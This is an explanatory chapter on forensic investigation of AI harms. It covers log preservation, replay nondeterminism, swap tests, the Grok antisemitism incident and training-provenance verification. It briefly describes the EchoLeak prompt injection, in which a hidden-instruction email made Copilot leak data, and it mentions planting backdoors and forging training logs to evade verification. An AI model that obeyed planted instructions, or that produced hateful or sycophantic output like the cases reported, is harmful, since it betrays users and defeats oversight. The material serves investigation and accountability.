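An adverse inference may help a claimant whose opponent lost the logs, but it gives an investigator nothing to test. To find out whether the clinic's leaflet or its instructions produced the ibuprofen answer, someone has to rebuild the assistant as it was on the day the patient used it and run it again.

### What to preserve first

The patient's lawyer should write at once to the clinic, the health company and the base-model developer, asking each to keep its records. The letter should list the records individually, because a clinic that has saved only the chat transcript may believe it has saved everything.

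| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A provider may run several versions under one product name, and they can answer differently |
| System prompt | An instruction to keep answers short could have squeezed out the warning |
| Conversation and memory | They show whether the assistant had been told about the warfarin, today or last month |
| Retrieved text | The model saw particular passages from the leaflets, as they stood that day |
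| Tool calls and responses | A failed look-up of the patient's medicines could explain a generic answer |
| Filter decisions | A filter may have blocked a first draft of the reply, or let a dangerous one through |
| Sampling settings | They determine how much replies vary from one run to the next |
| Software build and change history | They show what changed before the harm, and who changed it |

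Retrieved text is probably the easiest deployment record to lose. If a patient complains about an answer based on a clinic's leaflet, a responsible clinic will correct the leaflet right away. Unless it also keeps the old version and a record of which passages the software added to the prompt, nobody can reproduce what the model received.

The change history should cover every recent change, including those the company considers harmless. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had looked beneficial individually but might have tipped the model into sycophancy together. A log of only the change that engineers suspected would not have shown this possible combined effect.

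Deployment records need to be secured quickly because retention periods are short. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the health company has such an agreement with its base-model developer, the clinic may hold the only copy of the conversation.

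### What agents add

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. If the clinic's assistant could look up prescriptions and put medicines in a pharmacy basket, a transcript of the chat would leave out much of what happened.

Ezell and colleagues recommend complete logs of the inputs and outputs of each component, including the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, its tools and the user. They also want developers to record each tool's version, the errors it returned, how the agent got access to it, and its state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They recommend these records because similar failures can have quite different causes. They describe a customer-service agent that usually checks a person's order history but gives generic advice whenever a limit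 on requests blocks the look-up. A clinic assistant that normally reads the medication list could fail in the same way, and its reply would look like ignorance of drug interactions.

Some of this information is missing from the agent's own logs. For example, if an agent works in a browser, its log of page snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session. The user's computer may have a record of this, so a preservation plan for an agent should include the claimant's devices.

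Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators should keep these traces, which can reveal a false assumption or a misread instruction, but they shouldn't treat them as proof of why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues note that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories describe what happened but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's text from a trusted request, or it may have recognised the text as hostile and followed it anyway. To determine which happened, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for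 Copilot's defences.

Public incident reports can suggest what to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent". It describes work by Mylius in which language models inferred possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a failure could happen. An investigator still needs the private logs to tell which of these possible causes led to the failure.

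### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but a July 2026 regulation postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The new regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

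Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. From those dates:

- A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12).
- Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).
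- Providers must keep technical documentation available to authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service (Article 18).
- Authorities can obtain the logs from the provider on a reasoned request (Article 21).

These duties would help the warfarin patient less than they seem to. The clinic's assistant is high-risk only if it falls into one of the Act's categories. Software that its maker intends for treatment decisions may well count as a medical device, but an assistant that only passes on general health information may not. The Munich assistant from the earlier example also went on sale in January 2027, before the duties start to apply, so they will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that start date.

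Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Other systems have to record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation, and a company could argue that times, users and error codes are enough. An investigator might then find that nobody had logged the retrieved leaflet. The 10-year duty covers documents, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the old weights.

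Six months is also short compared with the three years that the Product Liability Directive gives a claimant to sue. But the directive does give the logging duty some force, because its recitals list the lack of a legally required logging function among the safety breaches that lead a court to presume a defect.

### Other users' conversations

A claimant may want other people's conversations as well as her own. If 200 patients asked the clinic's assistant about ibuprofen and warfarin in the same month, their transcripts would show how often it answered wrongly, without reconstructing anything. But the transcripts would also contain those patients' medical details.

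A copyright case in New York has tested how far a US court will go in granting such requests. News publishers and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to see whether it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to preserve and set aside, until further order, all output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

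The preserved logs were still hard to search. In a December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a little information, such as the date, stays searchable. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of them. The parties therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025).

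The parties then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search it and produce only conversations that shared terms or runs of words with the publishers' articles. It cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were of this kind, which would be 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. It also objected that de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers but leaves other private information, such as an account of someone's finances or immigration status.

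Wang ordered production of the full sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She found all 20 million conversations relevant, because those that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defences. US federal rules also require disclosure to be proportionate to the needs of the case, and she judged the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied her on privacy: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and restricting the plaintiffs' use of them through a protective order.

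District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That test is lenient, so another judge could weigh the competing interests differently. Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument for a targeted search, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

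For an injured person, the search that OpenAI proposed might work better than a sample chosen without regard to topic, which could contain very few questions about warfarin. A search for the two drug names would find more of them and expose fewer strangers' conversations. The patient can also consent to the release of her own conversation, which removes much of the privacy problem for the most important record.

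### A second copy of the data

Parties sometimes disagree about whether a record exists. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in which a Tesla Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 1 August 2025, a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025).

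For years the plaintiffs lacked the car's data from the moments around the collision. A self-described hacker working for them found it on a chip from the vehicle, according to a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review. Tesla later said in court that it had held the data on its servers all along. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, reports that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" within about three minutes of the crash. The article, which is strongly critical of Tesla throughout, accuses the company of deliberately withholding the snapshot. Tesla said that it had produced similar data in other lawsuits.

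According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Autopilot units at the time normally uploaded their crash data and then marked the car's own copy for deletion, so switching on the recovered unit near an internet connection could have put that data at risk. The hacker worked instead from a forensic copy of the unit's contents and found the missing files in minutes. Investigators should take the same precaution with a clinic's server or a patient's phone by copying the storage first and examining the copy.

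The recovered data became a key piece of evidence, though it's hard to say how much of the verdict depended on it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the main theories of defect as Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and its weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Plaintiffs could argue either theory without a crash log. The two vehicle-data experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) also focused on those failures, and did not suggest that the alleged deletion had inflamed the jury.

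Duplicate records are probably common in an AI supply chain, because each company's software passes text to the next. If the clinic has lost the patient's conversation, the health company may have the request that the clinic's software sent, and the base-model developer may have a copy on the machines that ran the model. Comparing copies can also reveal alterations. The system prompt saved by the clinic should match the one in the developer's log, and someone has to explain any difference.

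### Why one replay proves little

Once the records are secured, the next step is to put the patient's question to the assistant again. If it now warns her about ibuprofen, the clinic can't conclude from that one answer that nothing was wrong. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly by chance. If the original assistant gave the dangerous answer 23% of the time, a single replay would miss it 77% of the time, and ten replays would all miss it about 7% of the time.

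Engineers can remove this source of randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. The software then always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Most systems still don't give identical replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the outputs of greedy decoding differed between 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size.

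The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, usually with far fewer digits. The tiny errors make no difference when one token is clearly the most likely. When two tokens are almost tied, the errors can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example where the same prompt continues with "eggs" under one order of calculation and "butter" under another. For a drug question, the near-tie might be between "yes" and "check".

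The order of calculation depends partly on other users' requests, because servers process several requests together in a batch and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its sums. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites a finding by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this is a main reason commercial models give varying answers to identical requests. So the reply the patient received may have depended on how busy the server was that afternoon, which nobody can reconstruct from her transcript.

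Some methods make outputs more repeatable, but they work best if adopted before harm occurs. Calculating in 32-bit precision almost eliminated the variation in the 2025 experiments, and specially written software can make outputs bit-for-bit identical. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less demanding method that reduces disagreement between levels of precision and adds less than 4% delay on the hardware tested. That method doesn't guarantee identical outputs. A company that wants to be able to replay conversations exactly could adopt such methods now. If the clinic's assistant ran in 16-bit precision, however, even a perfectly repeatable 32-bit test would examine a slightly different calculation from the one that answered the patient.

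A changed model is a more serious obstacle than rounding. The provider may have retired the version that the patient used, or updated it without changing its name. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same version in the same runtime environment when an incident is severe enough. If the old version no longer exists, the investigator can test the most similar version available and compare it with conversations logged while the old version was in use. Tests on the substitute have some value if it makes the same kinds of mistake about as often as the original did, and very little otherwise.

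### The swap test

Because replies vary, the swap test compares rates of harmful replies. For the clinic's leaflet, it would go like this:

1. Rebuild the deployment from the preserved records, and confirm that it produces the patient's answer at least some of the time.
2. Write down what counts as a harmful reply before seeing any results. For example, a reply is harmful if it approves ibuprofen without mentioning the bleeding risk.
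3. Run the patient's exact input many times, with the earlier conversation and the retrieved text fixed.
4. Replace the leaflet passage with a corrected one, change nothing else, and run the input as many times again. Mix the two sets of runs together, so that a busy server or an unannounced update affects both.
5. Have people mark the replies without knowing which leaflet produced them.
6. Compare the two rates, with a margin for chance.

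The choice of replacement in step 4 is partly legal. If the claim is that the clinic carelessly used an incomplete leaflet, the proper replacement is the leaflet a careful clinic would have used. Removing the leaflet altogether would instead test how the assistant responds when it has to rely on its training.

Many systems build their retrieval search from the conversation, so a change in wording can bring up different documents. To test the prompt alone, an investigator should paste in the original passages by hand and test the live search separately. With an agent, the investigator should replay the recorded tool responses, which also prevents the test from taking real actions such as ordering medicines.

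For the comparison, let $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ be the shares of harmful replies with the original and corrected leaflets, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of runs. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

A method that produces 95% intervals captures the true difference in about 95 of every 100 experiments. With invented numbers for the leaflet, the results might be:

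| Runs per leaflet | Harmful, original | Harmful, corrected | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) | 20 points | −1 to 41 points |
| 200 | 46 (23%) | 8 (4%) | 19 points | 13 to 25 points |
| 2,000 | 460 (23%) | 80 (4%) | 19 points | 17 to 21 points |

Twenty runs can't rule out that the leaflet made no difference. The formula is also crude for such small counts, so a statistician would use an exact method. Two hundred runs are enough here, and 2,000 would add precision that the case probably doesn't need.

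The rates can also help establish but-for causation. With 200 runs, the original leaflet produced 46 harmful replies and the corrected one produced 8. Even if all 8 would have been harmful with either leaflet, the other 38 of the 46 depended on the original. So if the reply to the patient was typical of these runs, the chance that it depended on the incomplete leaflet is at least 38/46, or about 83%. Allowing for sampling error lowers that minimum to roughly 64%, still above one half. The model may also be a but-for cause.

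Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If none of $n$ runs is harmful, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 200 harmless replies, the rate could therefore still be 1.5%, which would affect many patients if the assistant is widely used. An investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once.

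Testing many components can make a harmless one look responsible. An investigator who swaps 20 harmless components and accepts any difference whose 95% interval excludes zero should expect about one false alarm. A party with a large computing budget could also keep testing until it finds a result that suggests someone else is responsible. Courts should ask how many comparisons an expert ran and whether the important result appeared again in fresh runs.

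### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours.

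To find the cause, xAI ran what it called ablations, tests that remove or swap out parts. It identified three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending the politically correct, a second to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the company blamed these instructions, not the underlying language model.

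This method is sensible and the answer is plausible, but the published account omits how many times xAI replayed each input, how often Grok turned hateful with and without each line, and whether any line was enough by itself to cause the hateful replies.

Outsiders could check the timing, since posts on X are timestamped. They could also read the system prompts that xAI publishes, though a published prompt may omit text that the company's software adds. PolitiFact reports that over the weekend of 4 July, days before the faulty update, xAI had changed the public prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from that change and how much from the hidden update.

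Grok's later behaviour doesn't establish the cause either. On 9 July Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, so anyone who put the same questions to the bot later was probably testing different weights. The Decoder found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. Grok had stopped praising Hitler, but that doesn't show this instruction was harmless, because the model and the other instructions had also changed.

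The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He was disputing the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into offensive posts, and Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The unprompted references are good evidence against the theory that Grok only echoed extremists. They are weaker evidence against the theory about the three lines, because an instruction to be blunt and engaging could also affect a reply to an innocent post.

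In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked for records that would help to resolve this. They wanted to know what process xAI had followed for its May and July updates, and whether tests before release had shown any warning signs. They also asked about xAI's promise in May, after an earlier incident it blamed on an unauthorised modification, to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. A change history would show whether the July update went through that review.

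Even if xAI's ablations were flawless, they could not measure what the model contributed, because they varied the instructions and kept the same model throughout. The statement that the fault was independent of the language model is probably true in the sense that the update didn't change the weights, but the weights may still have played a part. Testing this would require giving the same three lines and the same posts to other models. If most of them stayed civil, Grok's training would also be a but-for cause of what it wrote. xAI itself said that the lines had steered Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances. Requests for a blunt, human, engaging tone are fairly common, and a better-trained model might have met them without abandoning those values.

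xAI controlled both the instructions and the model, so distinguishing between them made little difference to who should answer for Grok. In the warfarin case, the distinction could decide who pays. The base-model developer could run an honest ablation, show that the warning returns when the clinic's instruction to keep answers short is removed, and declare the model sound. The clinic should respond by giving the same instruction to comparable models. If their short replies still mention bleeding, the instruction doesn't fully explain the omission, and the investigator has to examine how the developer's model was trained.

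## Establishing what went into the training run

If changes to the prompt and the leaflet don't fully explain the ibuprofen answer, the investigator has to look at the training. Two companies shaped the assistant's weights, first the base-model developer and then the health company, and either might give an incomplete or false account of what it did. The investigator first has to establish which data, code and settings each company used.

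### What a training record should contain

A good provenance record allows someone else to repeat the run. For the health company's fine-tuning, it would have these entries:

| Entry | What the company records | What an investigator can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest | Every sample conversation, with its source, supplier, licence and digital fingerprint | Whether a particular conversation was in the set |
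| Data order | The random seed and the conversations in each batch | Which examples came just before a change in behaviour |
| Code and settings | Software versions, learning rate (the size of each adjustment), passes over the data | Whether a repeat run follows the same procedure |
| Checkpoints | The weights at regular intervals, with everything needed to resume training | When the wrong answer first appeared |
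| Reward models and graders | The exact version of any model that scored or wrote training answers | Whether the scoring favoured reassurance over warnings |
| Parent model | The supplier and fingerprint of the base model's weights | Which model the company started from |
| Approvals | Who approved each item, when, and which test results they had | Who knew about a problem |

The checkpoints need to contain more than weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that training software also carries running averages, a random-number state and its place in the dataset from one step to the next. Without these, a repeat run can diverge from the original even if it starts from the right weights.

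Companies can easily overlook the reward models, which never reach the customer. In OpenAI's goblin case, a reward signal that favoured creature words was part of the cause, and a list of training texts would not have revealed it. Records of approvals do not help anyone repeat the run, but they could decide a negligence claim. If a manager approved the sample conversations after seeing the model recommend ibuprofen to a warfarin patient, the company would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

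### Hashes, signatures and time stamps

The digital fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. The health company could hash each of its 5,000 conversations, list the hashes and then hash the list. The final hash commits the company to the whole dataset without revealing what patients wrote.

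The company adds a digital signature to that string using a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is the company's. A time stamp from an independent service shows that the string existed on a certain date. Suppose the company sealed its record in this way in March and the patient complained in June. If the files produced in court still match the string, the company hasn't altered them since March. A record sealed in July would be much weaker evidence, because the company could have altered it after learning of the complaint.

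None of this proves that the record was accurate in March. The company could have left 200 conversations off the list, or signed settings it never used, and the hashes would still match. If the company deletes the conversations, nobody can rebuild them from the hashes. Reformatting a text also changes its hash, so an investigator who searches the manifest for a particular forum post may miss a copy with different spacing.

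### Replaying a claimed history

To test whether a record is true, an outsider can repeat parts of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a procedure for this, mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model:

1. During training, the company saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also logs the settings, the examples used at each step and a hash of those examples.
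2. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it, and time-stamps or publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the starting point. Random starting weights should pass a statistical test. If the company started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, which creates a chain of proofs back to the first random weights.
4. The verifier picks the largest changes in the weights, loads the checkpoint before each one and repeats the next $k$ steps with the logged data.
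5. The log passes if each repeated checkpoint $W'$ lies close enough to the logged one, $W$:

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because the rounding differences that change a model's answers also affect its training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance, and the practice of checking only the largest changes, to produce false logs that passed verification with a small fraction of the computation needed for real training. The team included everyone who wrote the original proposal, which makes the criticism hard to dismiss. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*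 (2024) still treated the problem as unsolved.

Proof-of-learning also guards against a different kind of dishonesty from the one that matters most here. It is meant to stop people from claiming a model that they never paid to train. The health company did pay for its training, but it might want to hide which conversations it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed "proof-of-training-data" for this situation. Before training, the company hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed:

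$$s = H\big(h_1 \,\Vert\, h_2 \,\Vert\, \cdots \,\Vert\, h_n \,\Vert\, r\big), \qquad h_i = H(d_i)$$

$H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of example $d_i$, $n$ is the number of examples, $r$ is a number the company chooses, and $\Vert$ joins strings end to end. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example would scramble the entire order, so the company can't later substitute a less incriminating dataset and leave the rest of its account unchanged.

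The company then gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recalculates the seed and looks for a trace that training leaves in the weights: for a while, a model predicts the examples it has just trained on unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is prediction error. In an honest history, $M$ jumps at the checkpoint right after the model trained on $d$ and then declines slowly. If the jump is missing, the company may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint, and the verifier can retrain that segment to find out. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, these tests caught both kinds of cheating. They used 1% of the data, and their estimated cost was about 1.3% of the original training.

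Hidden extra data is much harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for examples that nobody has disclosed. The verifier can expose a large addition by retraining the segment that contains it, but would miss a modest addition in a few segments, or the handful of examples needed to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data. This is a serious gap for an investigator, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train models on reward signals.

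If training gave identical results on every machine, the verifier would not have to allow for small differences, and repeating a step would reveal even one undeclared example in it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved identical results across three types of graphics processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters (the individual weights). Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) then trained a model with 1.6 billion in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware and expect a bit-for-bit identical result. Checking the whole run would take many volunteers. Training this way also cost about five times as much as training with standard optimised software, and few commercial developers would accept that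 for a large base model just to have better evidence in a possible lawsuit.

Fine-tuning is far easier to check. If the health company used batches of 75 conversations, its three passes over 5,000 conversations took 200 steps. Suppose its cloud provider altered $v$ of those $N = 200$ steps, and an auditor checks $s$ steps at random. The chance of picking at least one altered step is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-v}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

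Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks have a 5% chance of finding an altered step if one of the 200 was altered, 23% if five were and 41% if ten were. These odds are poor, but an auditor could repeat all 200 steps for roughly the cost of the original fine-tuning, which by the earlier estimate is a millionth of the cost of training the base model. This is also technically realistic, because 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters gave identical results when Xia and colleagues repeated them.

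Xia and colleagues also tried to save work by checking steps with unusual logged values first. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When the simulated cheating consisted of skipped updates, the affected steps didn't look unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than random checking. For a run of 200 steps, checking every step seems wiser.

Replay normally gives the verifier access to the training data, which here includes conversations about people's health. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the verifier holds only hashes, and the company opens the data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal less, because it shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without disclosing its inputs. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes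 proving a training run this way as substantially harder than proving a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for models of up to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on synthetic data and adding them up. For now, a confidentiality order and an independent expert look more practical.

### Whether one model descends from another

The parties can also dispute which base model was used. If the health company won't name the model, the patient doesn't know which developer supplied it. A developer might deny that a faulty assistant contains its model.

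An expert who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, and the units within a layer of the network have no natural order, so a copy of a model with its units shuffled was just as likely to arise as the original. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to calculate a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as closely as these two. A tiny p-value shows that the models share an origin. It doesn't show which came first, and they may be separate fine-tunes of the same base model.

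When the suspect model's weights are unavailable, the original developer's training record can help show whether the model derives from the developer's. Language models tend to memorise later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the suspect model predicts the developer's examples better the later they appeared in training. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend, whatever data it was trained on. The test gives an exact p-value, but it requires the developer to have kept a record of the order.

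Other tests need only the two models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether the suspect model agrees with the supposed parent more often than with unrelated models. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that uses multiple-choice questions to which the parent consistently gives an unusual wrong answer. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, as they are when a teacher suspects copying.

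| Test | Access needed | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffling the units on purpose defeats the exact version |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect model's word probabilities and the original training order | p-value of about $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six of over 40 fine-tunes | Needs the original developer's records |
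| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | Found 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of its positive results were right | Much less accurate when the models use different prompt formats |
| *Stemma* | Answers only | Found 88% of related pairs with 1% false positives | A company that knows the questions could train its model to avoid detection |

Detection rates depend heavily on prompt format. In Stemma's comparison, which mixed formats as real deployments do, older tests that relied on answers alone found at most 19% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. The best of them found 82% with matching raw prompts.

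Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem if the expert tests many candidates. Suppose the patient's expert tests the health model against 50 base models, one of which is the real parent. On average, the test will produce 0.88 true matches and 0.49 false ones, so about a third of matches will be wrong. *Stemma* warns against relying on its score alone. A match would be a good reason to ask a court for the health company's purchase records, which could settle which base model the company used.

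All of these tests check whether one model's weights derive from another's. A company can also train a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation), and Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent even though it may have picked up the other model's behaviour. To detect distillation, a developer can plant subtle statistical marks in its model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports a method that lowers the expected false-positive rate from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same answer quality. This works only if the developer planted the marks before anyone copied the answers.

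### When the training data is missing or withheld

Suppose the base-model developer won't disclose its dataset, and the patient's lawyer suspects that it included a 2012 forum post claiming that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. An expert could try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular text. In the simplest version, the expert measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the post. Training on a text raises those probabilities, so high values suggest that the post was in the data, but they could also mean that the post is full of common phrases.

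In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue that a membership inference test can't support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular post. To be convincing, an expert has to give the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would point to the post if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that rate properly would require training models in the same way without the post. The lawyer making the accusation can't do that, and doesn't know what else was in the dataset.

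To estimate the error rate of a test for whether a text was in the training data, researchers have often used texts that the model can't have trained on, such as posts written after its training ended. But a post from 2026 differs from one written in 2012 in its slang, its drug names and the news it mentions. A test that separates the two groups may only be detecting their age. If so, its apparent error rate can't be used to judge its result on the 2012 post.

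Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of proof. The first is the model reproducing a long text that it could hardly have produced by chance. The second is a test that an author sets up before publishing. The author writes, say, 1,000 equally plausible versions of a meaningless sentence, picks one at random to publish and keeps the rest secret. If the model later assigns the published version a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that happening without training on it is 1 in 1,000. The calculation works because the author made the random choice and knows the odds. This test can't be used on an old forum post in which nobody planted such a sentence.

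Later work partly answers the objection. Kuditipudi and colleagues get exact error rates, but they too rely on a random choice that someone actually made, in their case the developer's shuffling of the data. Their result supports Zhang and colleagues' point more than it refutes it, and their method is of little use against a developer that withholds the training order. Another approach compares a model's performance on texts an owner published with its performance on similar texts the owner held back. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that this works only while the held-back texts stay private, since otherwise a developer can train on those too. The comparison is also fair only if the owner chose at random which texts to hold back.

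A third answer is to test for a dataset as a whole instead of for individual texts. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) looks for a dataset's distinctive vocabulary in a model's answers. The vocabulary persisted even when the trainer had disguised the data, whereas existing membership tests failed to detect that the model had been trained on it. This could be a useful lead if the health company is suspected of using another firm's conversations. It has an obvious weakness as proof, because two companies that write reassuring health advice may sound alike without either having copied the other.

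Because the older membership tests fail, a negative result doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to use one to clear itself while withholding the manifest.

### Memorised text in court

Extraction is more direct. The expert gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it continues word for word. A model that had never trained on the text, but could guess each next token correctly half the time, would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about once in a thousand trillion attempts ($2^{-50}$). Extraction therefore largely avoids the false-positive problem if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt didn't supply it. A famous quotation is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned it from any of thousands of websites.

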